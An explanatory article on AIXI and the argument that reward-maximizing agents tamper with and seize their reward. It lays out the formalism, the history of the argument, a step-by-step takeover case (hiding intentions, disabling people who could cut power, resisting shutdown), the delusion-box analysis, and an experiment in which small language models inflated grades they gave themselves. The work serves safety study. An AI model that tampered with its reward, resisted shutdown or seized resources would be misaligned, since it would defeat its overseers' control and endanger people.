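# AIXI and the Argument That Reward-Maximizing Agents Seize Control of Their Reward

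## What AIXI is and what it means to seize reward

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe what a maximally intelligent agent would do with unlimited computing power. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computable hypothesis about them, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and at each step picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

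AIXI's definition fits on one line, so people can ask exact questions about how such an agent would behave, including whether it would take control of its own reward and of anything that could interrupt that reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI's drive to maximize reward would "arguably" lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. How strong the case for this claim is depends on the details of the definition.

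### Actions, percepts and the horizon

The agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$ consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a humanoid robot. Its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs, its observations come from cameras and microphones, and its reward combines battery level with marks from a teacher. The history is the full record of past actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. An environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the latest action. The theory does not require that situations recur or that mistakes can be undone.

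The agent receives its reward as part of its input, along with observations such as a camera image. Its designers may give a reward of 1 because a room is clean, but the agent's definition includes only the number, not the state of the room.

Rewards usually lie between 0 and 1. The designer also has to choose a horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent counts reward. One option is a cut-off: the agent adds up rewards until step $m$, its lifetime, and ignores everything later. The other is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the common geometric form,

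$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1 as well. There is no sharp cut-off here, but there is an effective one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight; with $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 459 steps. Nothing in the theory singles out a correct value.

### Weighing every program

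An agent that knew its true environment, which the literature calls $\mu$, would only have to plan. AIXI does not know $\mu$, so it plans with a weighted mixture of hypotheses, written $\xi$. (The "XI" in the name spells out that Greek letter.)

Each hypothesis is a computer program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and 20 extra bits reduce it to about a millionth. This is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting sequences. If the machine were fed coin flips instead of a program, $2^{-\ell(q)}$ would be the chance that the flips spelled out $q$. Hutter traces the idea to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts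 and Ockham's preference for the simple ones. Noisy environments need no special treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The length of a program, and therefore its weight, depends on the machine that runs it. The choice of machine matters little in the long run for pure prediction, but it can matter a great deal for AIXI, where some choices produce priors that badly mislead the agent.

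Learning consists of Bayesian updating. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ after a history as

$$w_\nu(\text{history}) = w_\nu \cdot \frac{\nu(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions})}{\xi(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions})}.$$

A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned them a lower one. A single wrong percept permanently eliminates a deterministic program, and the remaining programs share its weight. The agent's actions appear only after the conditioning bar, so AIXI learns from its percepts and does not treat its own actions as evidence.

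Some programs print percepts for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can filter them all out in advance. A hypothesis under which percepts may stop leaves some probability unassigned, and this missing probability is called the semimeasure loss. Martin and colleagues interpreted it as the agent's chance of death and proved that a reward maximizer values the end of its percepts exactly as it values a reward of zero forever. With rewards from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible outcome, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, zero becomes the best possible outcome and the same agent seeks death. However, Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss corresponds to any real danger.

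### The action rule

In its simplest version, with lifetime $m$, AIXI chooses its action at step $k$ by

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from the first step to the end of the agent's life, and collects every program $q$ that prints exactly those percepts when the machine $U$ runs it on those actions. The total weight of these programs measures how probable that future is. The sequence includes the actual past, so a program that got the past wrong never enters the sum. That is where the Bayesian updating happens. (The weights do not add up to 1, but dividing all of them by the same number would leave every comparison between actions as it was.)

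The square bracket holds the reward from now until $m$, which is the only thing the agent maximizes. To its left, sums and maxima alternate in the order of events. Each sum over $o\,r$ averages over the percepts the environment might produce, and each max over $a$ picks the agent's best action. The agent will have seen percept $k$ before it chooses $a_{k+1}$, so its choice can depend on that percept. A plan is therefore a branching tree with an action for every possible percept. A chess program searches a similar tree, but it assumes the worst from its opponent, whereas AIXI takes an average. The leading $\arg\max$ returns the best first action. The agent performs it, receives one percept, and repeats the entire calculation.

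Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* places AIXI in a wider family of agents, each defined by a utility function over histories, a horizon, and a prior over programs. AIXI is the member whose utility is the latest reward and whose prior is $2^{-\ell(q)}$. One can change each of the three settings independently, and so ask which of them the argument about reward depends on.

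### A toy case

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits, though real programs are far longer. Their weights are $1/8$ and $1/32$, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has two actions. Action L gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs. Action R gives a reward of 0 under the 3-bit program and 1 under the 5-bit program.

With one step left, L is worth 0.6 and R is worth $0.8\times 0 + 0.2\times 1 = 0.2$. The agent picks L.

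With ten steps left, choosing L throughout brings a total reward of 6.0. Trying R once is still a gamble, but it now also lets the agent rule out one of the two programs, since they predict different rewards for R. With probability 0.2, R gives a reward of 1, which rules out the 3-bit program, and the agent keeps choosing R for a total of 10. With probability 0.8, R gives 0, which rules out the 5-bit program, and the agent returns to L for the remaining nine steps, which bring 5.4. The average is $0.2\times 10+0.8\times 5.4=6.32$. This is more than 6.0, so the agent tries R first.

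| Steps left | L every time | R once, then whichever action proved better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 7 | 4.20 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.32 |

The two plans are equally good over six steps, and the experiment is better over seven or more. Without any added curiosity, the agent explores when the information is worth more than the reward it gives up to get it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent stops exploring once it is certain enough.

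It can also stop too early, or never begin. Give the same agent an endless life with a discount factor of 0.8. Choosing L forever is worth 0.6, while trying R first is worth $0.2+0.8\times 0.6\times 0.8=0.584$. The agent picks L. Since both programs predicted 0.6, the reward teaches it nothing, and at the next step it faces the same choice with the same weights. It will choose L forever. If the 5-bit program happens to be the true one, the agent collects 0.6 per step for eternity with 1 per step within reach. (With a discount factor above $5/6$ it would have tried R.)

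### In what sense AIXI is optimal

The agent in that last example makes no mistake by its own standards, and AIXI is optimal in the same sense. It gets the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This is close to true by definition, since AIXI is the policy that maximizes that average. Genewein and colleagues say explicitly that being optimal on average does not mean getting the highest reward in each environment.

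Most stronger guarantees have been disproved. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, credit Laurent Orseau with showing that AIXI does not converge to the best behaviour in every computable environment. They explain that an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward before it has explored enough, so the biases of its prior can last forever. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may stay wrong about actions it never tries. Kim and Lee cite a more general result. For every deterministic policy and every tolerance below a quarter of the reward range, there is some environment in which the policy does not reliably come within that tolerance of the best achievable value.

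Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, even one that does nothing. Whenever a rival policy acts differently, there is an environment that from then on gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever, so the rival never dominates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 work on agents that model one another, still describes AIXI as a "theoretical gold standard" for a single agent, but acknowledges that a bad prior can keep it from ever acting optimally.

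An argument that AIXI would seize control of its reward has to show that hypotheses under which such control yields more reward carry enough weight, and that the horizon is long enough to make acting on them worthwhile. The definition of AIXI does not imply that it would find the best strategy and that this strategy is to control the reward.

No one can run AIXI to see what it would do. Its sum ranges over infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program that has not yet printed its next percept ever will. Hutter calls the actions limit-computable, meaning that a procedure exists whose guesses eventually settle on the right action but which gives no signal when they have settled. Finding exactly the best action, rather than one close to it, may be harder still, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter,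 2025). Computable approximations of AIXI exist and have learned simple games such as Pac-Man. AIXI itself is incomputable, so it is not among the programs it considers, and it treats its world as separate from itself, much as a player treats a video game.

### Tampering and seizure

Reward tampering means changing the reward signal, or the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. In any real system, something physical has to produce the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this is typically software that turns information about the state of the world into a number. An agent that maximizes the number may have an incentive to alter the software or its output. If the software is still learning from human feedback, the agent may also interfere with that learning. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is supposed to find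 out whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but discovers that it gets more reward by rewriting its own reward function and avoiding correction. Tampering is often called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed levers to stimulate their own brains. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe the result as "decoupling the reward from its intended referent".

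A common view is that an agent does nothing more once it has seized its reward. The forum question *Artificial intelligence wireheading* predicts that an advanced AI would "brick" itself, losing interest in everything, including commands. Tampering would then be an expensive nuisance. This view is based on an analogy with drug addiction, and it depends on the machine's thinking being impaired too. A contributor to another forum thread, *AGI and Wireheading*, notes that a flood of dopamine seems to interfere with thinking in humans, and that if the same happened in a machine, anyone could turn it off. Asked in 2012 whether AIXI would hack its reward system at all, Hutter also drew the drug comparison but answered "likely no", because the agent would die of it and its long-term reward would be small.

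Both answers assume that tampering damages the agent, but nothing in the definition of AIXI makes it do so. Reward enters the planning only in the square bracket, so a stream of 1s does not shorten the horizon or worsen the search through futures. Ring and Orseau noted that their reward-maximizing agent, unlike a human drug user, keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world. On the step after tampering, the agent therefore applies the same rule as before. Suppose it now gets 1 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and assigns a 1% chance to someone unplugging it immediately. That risk lowers its expected reward by 10 units, so any precaution that removes the risk and reduces expected reward by less than 10 is worth taking. Hutter's reason for doubting that AIXI would hack its reward also supports this conclusion. An agent that cares about long-term reward has reason to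 avoid tampering that gets it killed, and the same reason to look for a way to tamper and survive.

Reward seizure is tampering together with taking resources or power so that nothing can interrupt the reward. The dispute about AIXI concerns seizure. An agent that tampers and then sits idle has failed at its job, but its owners can switch it off and try again, whereas one that guards the result competes with them. Michael Cohen, in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, says such an agent can always use more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress" around its sensors. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) marks the distinction with the word "stable", stating that successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require "asserting control over all existing infrastructure". That is a conjecture about what an agent would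 need to do to secure its reward in the real world, which AIXI's formula does not specify.

An agent may also seize power before it tampers with its reward. Suppose that in the toy case L is the assigned task and R is an attempt to cover the camera that determines the reward. With ten steps left and a 0.2 chance of success, the agent tried R because a failure would lose it only one step. If its operators instead shut it down permanently after a failed attempt, R is worth $0.2\times 10=2$ against 6 for the task, and the agent keeps working unless the chance of success exceeds 0.6. Its good behaviour depends entirely on the operators' ability to shut it down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable reward maximizer would therefore hide its intentions and gather power first, and tamper only when nobody could stop it. On that account, the operators would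 never get the chance to shut down an idle, wireheaded machine.

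## Why the argument was first made about AIXI

### The first statements

Hutter defined AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and began presenting it that April. Two years later he posted a link to the paper on an internet mailing list and invited discussion. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers* (2002) with what appears to be the earliest statement of the problem.

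Dai began by noting that AIXI's designer wants it to achieve something, but AIXI only maximizes a number, so whatever judges its work has to be part of the environment. He argued that unless the judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit weaknesses in the judging and collect reward without achieving anything. He compared this to drug abuse. Assuming a clever enough judge would only shift the problem to the judge. Dai wanted the agent itself to evaluate the actual state of the world, since people care about things they will never observe, such as what happens after they die. He expected this to be very difficult.

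In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains that he leaves the judge outside the agent because humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". He adds that this arrangement does not stop the agent from becoming more intelligent than its environment. But Dai feared that very case, in which the agent is more intelligent than the people who grade it.

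Dai's message describes tampering, in which the agent cheats its judge without overpowering anyone. The more violent part of the argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on safe superintelligence. In 2003 he argued at length with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who hoped to learn how to make an AI moral by raising a young one and rewarding it for good behaviour. Yudkowsky worried that such training would appear to succeed. A selfish AI would behave well while it was weak, because good behaviour brought rewards, and would stop once it no longer needed its teachers. He offered to show that the same training plan would wipe out humanity if it were used on AIXI. He liked AIXI as a test because it was completely defined, so Goertzel could not answer that a component yet to be designed would solve the problem.

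That May, Yudkowsky made a similar objection to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training an AI to value human happiness as it appears in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI just as well. The training would seem to work as long as the AI could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard's proposed learner was not AIXI, but the idea that a learner waits until it can win existed by 2003, more than twenty years before the recent papers that warn of it.

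By 2004 AIXI had become a standard point of comparison. In October of that year, Dai and Yudkowsky discussed the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change raises expected utility. Dai pointed out that if someone defined the utility function carelessly, the machine could not fix the error, and he did not see how anyone could define a safe one for a general AI. He called this a problem inherited from AIXI. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) agreed that this was "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell".

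### What Hutter thought

In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He regarded this as a problem with any intelligence superior to ours, not a fault of AIXI in particular. If there were no humans to manipulate, AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly, but he thought it would probably resist doing so, for the same reason he gave in 2012: it would not help the agent survive.

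In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter, AIXI's inventor, had come to see after some discussion that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying so and called these mainly open questions. Yudkowsky allowed that his memory might be wrong, and a colleague recalled overhearing a similar conversation, but with Schmidhuber. The anecdote is poor evidence that Hutter endorsed the argument at the time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper that he co-wrote, is better evidence of his views. It starts from AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" and proposes an agent designed to avoid it.

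### From AIXI to agents in general

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a broader argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, without relying on AIXI. He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Even a robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to resist being switched off. His argument later became a standard one for expecting AI systems to seek power.

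But Omohundro also thought that such systems would work hard to avoid wireheading. His example was a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which counts its wins in memory. It could simply increase the counter. But if the machine represents chess and winning correctly, it will predict that changing the counter wins no games and will leave the counter alone.

Unlike this machine, AIXI maximizes the counter itself. Omohundro's argument about resources and self-protection still applies to AIXI, but his reason for expecting honest play does not. This may explain some of the disagreement that followed, since people can disagree without either side being mistaken if one is picturing a machine with goals about the world and the other a reward maximizer. Roman Yampolskiy, who surveyed the literature in 2013, concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for sufficiently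 capable self-improving machines, "despite opinion of many" that they would choose not to do it.

Formal work on AIXI-like agents had resumed by 2011. That year, Ring and Orseau modelled agents that can rewrite their own percepts, and Daniel Dewey proposed replacing reward with a utility function. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider audience in 2014. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* credits Bostrom with the claim that a reinforcement learner would take over in order to control its reward.

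### Why AIXI was a good test case

Claims about future AI are hard to test because the systems do not exist yet, and anyone can imagine one that behaves differently. AIXI has a fixed definition, so claims can be checked against it. Alignment Forum's *Unbounded analysis* uses the history of chess to explain why this is useful. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not determine the next the way a step in a calculation does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly, given enough computing power, by searching the tree of all legal moves. Nobody could run it, and another 47 years passed before a computer beat the world champion. But Shannon's program showed what a chess player has to compute, which Poe had not understood.

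AIXI is a similar program for pursuing reward in an unknown world. According to the same article, it was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, so it was the first case where anyone could point to a mismatch between an agent's goals and human values "in a completely pinned-down way". Defenders of a vaguer design can always say that the finished system would understand what its makers meant. AIXI may well be able to predict what its makers meant, but its action rule selects actions only by expected reward.

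The other attraction is AIXI's ability to plan. A weaker machine might never tamper with its reward because the idea would not occur to it. Yudkowsky (2015) compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics exercise, which is unrealistic but which students need to understand before they try anything harder. Yudkowsky and Muhia, in *AIXI*, say that to a first approximation it could solve every ordinary problem that a human or an "intergalactic civilization" could. Its search is exhaustive, so it cannot overlook an opportunity to tamper. (It can still give the relevant hypothesis too little weight. The toy agent that chose L forever had not overlooked R.)

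This clarity has a drawback. *Unbounded analysis* warns that errors in reasoning about a program are more likely to go unnoticed when nobody can run it. All the early claims about AIXI are predictions from a formula, often made in a few sentences of an email, and no experiment with AIXI itself could have corrected them.

### The argument step by step

The early discussions contain the pieces of the argument, but the messages described above do not set it out in full. Put together, it goes like this:

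1. AIXI compares possible futures only by the rewards it would receive in them.
2. Some of the hypotheses that fit its history describe worlds in which certain actions change the reward signal, so that high reward arrives whether or not anyone does the task.
3. AIXI includes these hypotheses when it looks for the best plan. If it is unsure which actions change the signal, it investigates whenever the information is worth the cost.
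4. With enough time left, a permanently high signal is worth more than the task would pay, even allowing for the cost and risk of obtaining it. AIXI therefore tampers with its reward.
5. The agent keeps acting and receiving reward afterwards. Its reward is now as high as it can be, so the main thing that could still lower the total is an interruption.
6. Some of its actions make an interruption less likely, such as disabling people who could cut the power, or gathering resources for repairs and defence. AIXI takes those actions, and so it seizes its reward.

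The fourth step of the argument depends on the numbers. Suppose a teacher rewards the agent by pressing a button, and doing the task earns 0.6 per time step. The agent could instead spend 20 time steps without reward getting hold of the button, and then receive 1 per time step. If $m$ time steps remain, the agent earns $0.6m$ by doing the task and $m-20$ by taking the button. These totals are equal when $m = 50$. With 40 time steps left, the agent does the task, but with 1,000 left it takes the button, which earns 980 instead of 600.

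However, if the teacher permanently shuts the agent down after a failed attempt, a long horizon cannot make up for a low chance of success. As with the covered camera, the chance then has to exceed 0.6 no matter how many steps remain, because the agent would lose all its future reward if it failed.

### The six properties

Each step of the argument uses one property of the agent or its situation. AIXI has the first three properties below by definition, though the second needs a qualification. The rest depend on how someone sets AIXI up and on its environment.

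AIXI's utility is the sum of the rewards in its percepts, so it depends only on those percepts. When there are only two possible rewards, Hutter interprets 1 as "good" or "correct" and 0 as "bad" or "error", but these labels are not part of the formula. Wyeth and Hutter have since generalized AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible interaction history.

AIXI's hypotheses include worlds where the agent can alter its reward signal. AIXI assumes only that its environment is computable, and a program can simulate a button, a wire and a robot arm that reaches both, so the mixture includes such programs by definition. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne took up the separate question of how much weight these programs have after a given history.

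*The agent plans rationally and will give up reward to gain information.* AIXI's action rule defines this behavior. The rule includes the value of an experiment, which is why the toy agent gave up a guaranteed reward of 0.6 to find out what R would do.

The argument assumes that the designer chooses a long horizon, since AIXI needs a horizon but its definition doesn't specify the length. Hutter initially takes the agent's lifetime to be "large but finite", mainly because the total reward over an infinite lifetime may not have a well-defined limit.

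The argument assumes that reward keeps arriving while the agent acts. Hutter's basic model guarantees a reward in every cycle, but for a physical machine, the argument must assume that tampering leaves the computer and its input working. Hutter's prediction that AIXI would die from hacking its reward contradicts this assumption.

*The agent's actions can in fact secure the signal.* This assumption is purely about the agent's situation. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines with "mutually inaccessible" work tapes, so the agent can influence the environment only by writing actions on a shared tape. The environment's program determines whether any sequence of actions will make the environment return a reward of 1 from then on. If the program ignores the agent's actions, nothing the agent does will secure its reward.

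## The delusion box: reward as an input the agent can alter

In 2011, Ring and Orseau described an environment that makes altering the reward about as easy as possible, and asked which kinds of agent would do it. They placed a device called a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. The box represents any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

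They contrast this with a more familiar mistake. A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward without hitting anything, and the robot would soon learn to drive in circles. A better reward rule would fix that robot but would not help against a delusion box, because the box can overwrite whatever number the rule produces.

### How the box works

The environment has two parts. The inner environment contains the task and whoever judges it, and at each step it produces a percept $o^e_t$. The box runs a program $d_t$ on this percept, and the agent receives only the result:

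$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

Each of the agent's actions is a pair $a_t=\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The agent sends the program $d_t$ to the box and the action $a^e_t$ to the inner environment, where it might move a robot's arm. The box initially passes every percept through unchanged. The agent can tamper with its percepts by sending a program such as "replace the reward with 1 and leave the camera image alone".

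The agent does not know any of this in advance, so it has to learn from experience that one part of its action changes what it receives.

### Four agents

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does, each with some prior $\rho$ over programs. The agents differ in what counts as utility and how they weight the future.

| Agent | Utility after history $h$ | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
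| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, with the weight halving at each step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that still fit the history | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

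AIXI is a reward-seeking agent. Ring and Orseau concluded that the first three agents would use the box to deceive themselves and that the knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently do so.

### When the reward-seeking agent uses the box

Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to a box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step it expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone.

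If the agent sends the program that prints a reward of 1, it gets 1 per step in every world with a box. In a world without one, the same action has some other effect, and at worst the reward is 0. Using the box is therefore worth at least

$$v_{\text{yes}} \ge P\cdot 1+(1-P)\cdot 0 = P.$$

If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets $\bar r$ in the worlds with a box and at best 1 in the others:

$$v_{\text{no}} \le P\bar r+(1-P)\cdot 1 = 1-P(1-\bar r).$$

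The agent is sure to prefer the box once the lowest possible value of using it exceeds the highest possible value of abstaining. That happens when $P>1-P(1-\bar r)$, which rearranges to

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that gets no reward without tampering uses the box once $P$ exceeds 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.67 when the average reward is 0.5 and to 0.91 when it is 0.9, so the agent has to be more certain when the task gives more reward. At $\bar r=1$ the threshold reaches 1, and the agent has no reason to tamper because it already receives the maximum.

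These thresholds are upper limits, because Ring and Orseau compare the worst result of trying the box with the best result of abstaining. The agent may well use the box at lower probabilities. Under a milder assumption, the agent earns 0.9 per step from its task whether or not a box exists, and sending a useless program in a world without a box lowers its reward by $c$ per step. It then uses the box when $P>c/(0.1+c)$. The threshold is 0.5 when $c=0.1$ and about 0.09 when $c=0.01$. When $c=0$, any probability above zero is enough.

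The horizon does not appear in the formula. Taking the teacher's button gave the agent more reward only over a long enough horizon, whereas the box gives it more reward from the first step. An agent that believes the box works therefore has reason to use it even if it looks only one step ahead.

The argument also doesn't use a preference for simple hypotheses. Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that it works for any probability distribution over histories. A simplicity prior affects how much weight the box gets and how fast that weight grows, but an agent with quite different beliefs would tamper at the same value of $P$.

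*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which the agent acts only once. A judge looks at a chessboard and gives an inner reward of 1 if the agent has won and $-1$ if it has lost. A "self-delusion function", which depends on the state of the world, then converts this inner reward into the reward the agent receives. If the agent has rigged its sensor, the function returns 1 whatever the judge decided. The agent ranks its actions by the reward it expects to receive, so it rigs the sensor when it is nearly certain that this will work. Everitt and Hutter compare this with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers perfectly pleasant delusions. They say a reward-maximizing agent would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

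### A proved version and a small experiment

Ring and Orseau offered "statements" supported by "arguments", which they said were less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard also judged that the arguments, despite their formal style, were not complete proofs. A later lemma supplies much of the missing proof for the reward-seeking agent. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent that already knows how its world works, including what the box does. They assume that one action always yields an expected reward of 1, that this action is available in every state, and that working on the task yields at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per step.

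Tampering at every step is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and no policy can earn more. If the agent first spends one step on the task, it gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards, so it loses at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ by delaying. This is true for every discount factor, including 0, where the agent cares only about the next reward.

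Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. In one version, each model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. This works like a very simple delusion box, since part of the model's output determines its reward. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with an outside grader.

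Some of this inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their self-assigned grades did not count as reward, compared with about 0.92 when they did. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three quarters of the answers right, so tampering did not always replace doing the task. The lemma also concerns an optimal planner, whereas the experiment's training procedure only reinforced outputs that came before high rewards.

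### The goal-seeking agent

Unsurprisingly, the reward-seeking agent uses the box, since its reward is part of the percept and the box rewrites percepts. The goal-seeking agent is a better test because it has no reward signal and no teacher. Its designers build in a goal, and it gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches that goal. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching it.

In Ring and Orseau's definition, the agent's observations alone determine whether it has reached its goal. A robot's designers might want it to climb a mountain and define success as an altimeter reading of 3,000 metres. The robot can then succeed either by climbing or by programming the delusion box to show that reading.

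Let $n$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, and let $l$ be the number of steps needed to achieve the goal by acting in the inner environment. Faking it is worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-n}$, and doing it honestly is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

$$P>2^{\,n-l}.$$

If the altimeter has to show the right height for 2 steps and the climb takes 12, the threshold is $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. With such steep discounting, a tiny chance of a quick fake is worth more than a certain but slow success. If the climb also took only 2 steps, the threshold would be 1, and the robot would have no reason to cheat under this argument.

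Taking away the reward signal does not solve the problem, because the robot's utility still depends on inputs that it can write itself. Hibbard proposes defining utility on a model of the world that the agent learns from both its observations and its actions.

### The prediction-seeking agent

This agent also has no reward signal and instead gets utility for predicting its next percept. Ring and Orseau count the mistakes it makes while learning. Each wrong prediction eliminates hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining weight, so an agent that gives the true hypothesis an initial weight of $2^{-100}$ may make about 100 mistakes before settling on it.

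The agent makes fewer mistakes learning that a box exists than learning exactly how the inner environment behaves, because the hypotheses that include a box have more combined weight than the single true hypothesis. If their combined weight starts at $1/8$, about 3 mistakes are enough. Once they make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to print something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts every output correctly from then on.

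This agent gets its perfect record by cutting itself off from real observations, and the goal-seeking agent also loses them while it feeds itself fake ones. The reward-seeking agent, however, can change the reward and leave the rest of the percept intact.

That separation is not always possible. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent in a grid that should push diamonds into a goal area. The software that computes its reward counts the diamonds in the agent's own view, and the agent can add fake ones, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The fake diamonds raise the reward but also block part of the view. An agent that needs the same observations to find its way around therefore has less reason to falsify them than an agent with a separate reward sensor, which can falsify its reward without obscuring its view.

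### The knowledge-seeking agent

The last agent tries to eliminate as many hypotheses as it can. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, so it acts to minimize the total prior weight of the programs that survive at some distant step.

Suppose worlds with a box have a total weight of 0.5, divided equally among five inner environments. If the agent programs the box to print zeros forever, it may rule out all the worlds without a box. But the five inner environments then all produce the same zeros, so the remaining weight never falls below 0.5. If the agent leaves the box alone and studies the inner environment, it may eliminate four of the five and reduce the weight to 0.1. The agent chooses this second option because a utility of $-0.1$ is better than $-0.5$.

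In MIRI's (formerly the Singularity Institute's) 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained more simply that an agent cannot learn anything by writing its own inputs, because it already knows what it will write. He suspected that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake.

This makes the diagnosis from the goal-seeking agent more precise, because the knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends only on its history. The other three agents fail because they can write inputs that score well whatever is happening in the inner environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* supports this with a different argument. If some fixed policy reliably performs a task, a reward function can avoid tampering with observations by depending on the agent's actions as well as its observations, and giving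 reward only while the agent follows that policy. The agent would then get no reward for fake diamonds. This solution has little practical use, since a designer who knew the policy could install it directly.

Ring and Orseau stated their result only for a knowledge-seeking agent that plans with the true environment. This agent is strange because it can foresee everything that will happen, yet its utility still measures how much a learner with the prior $\rho$ would find out. The argument is short because the agent can foresee that the box will leave the weight at 0.5 and that the inner environment will reduce it to 0.1.

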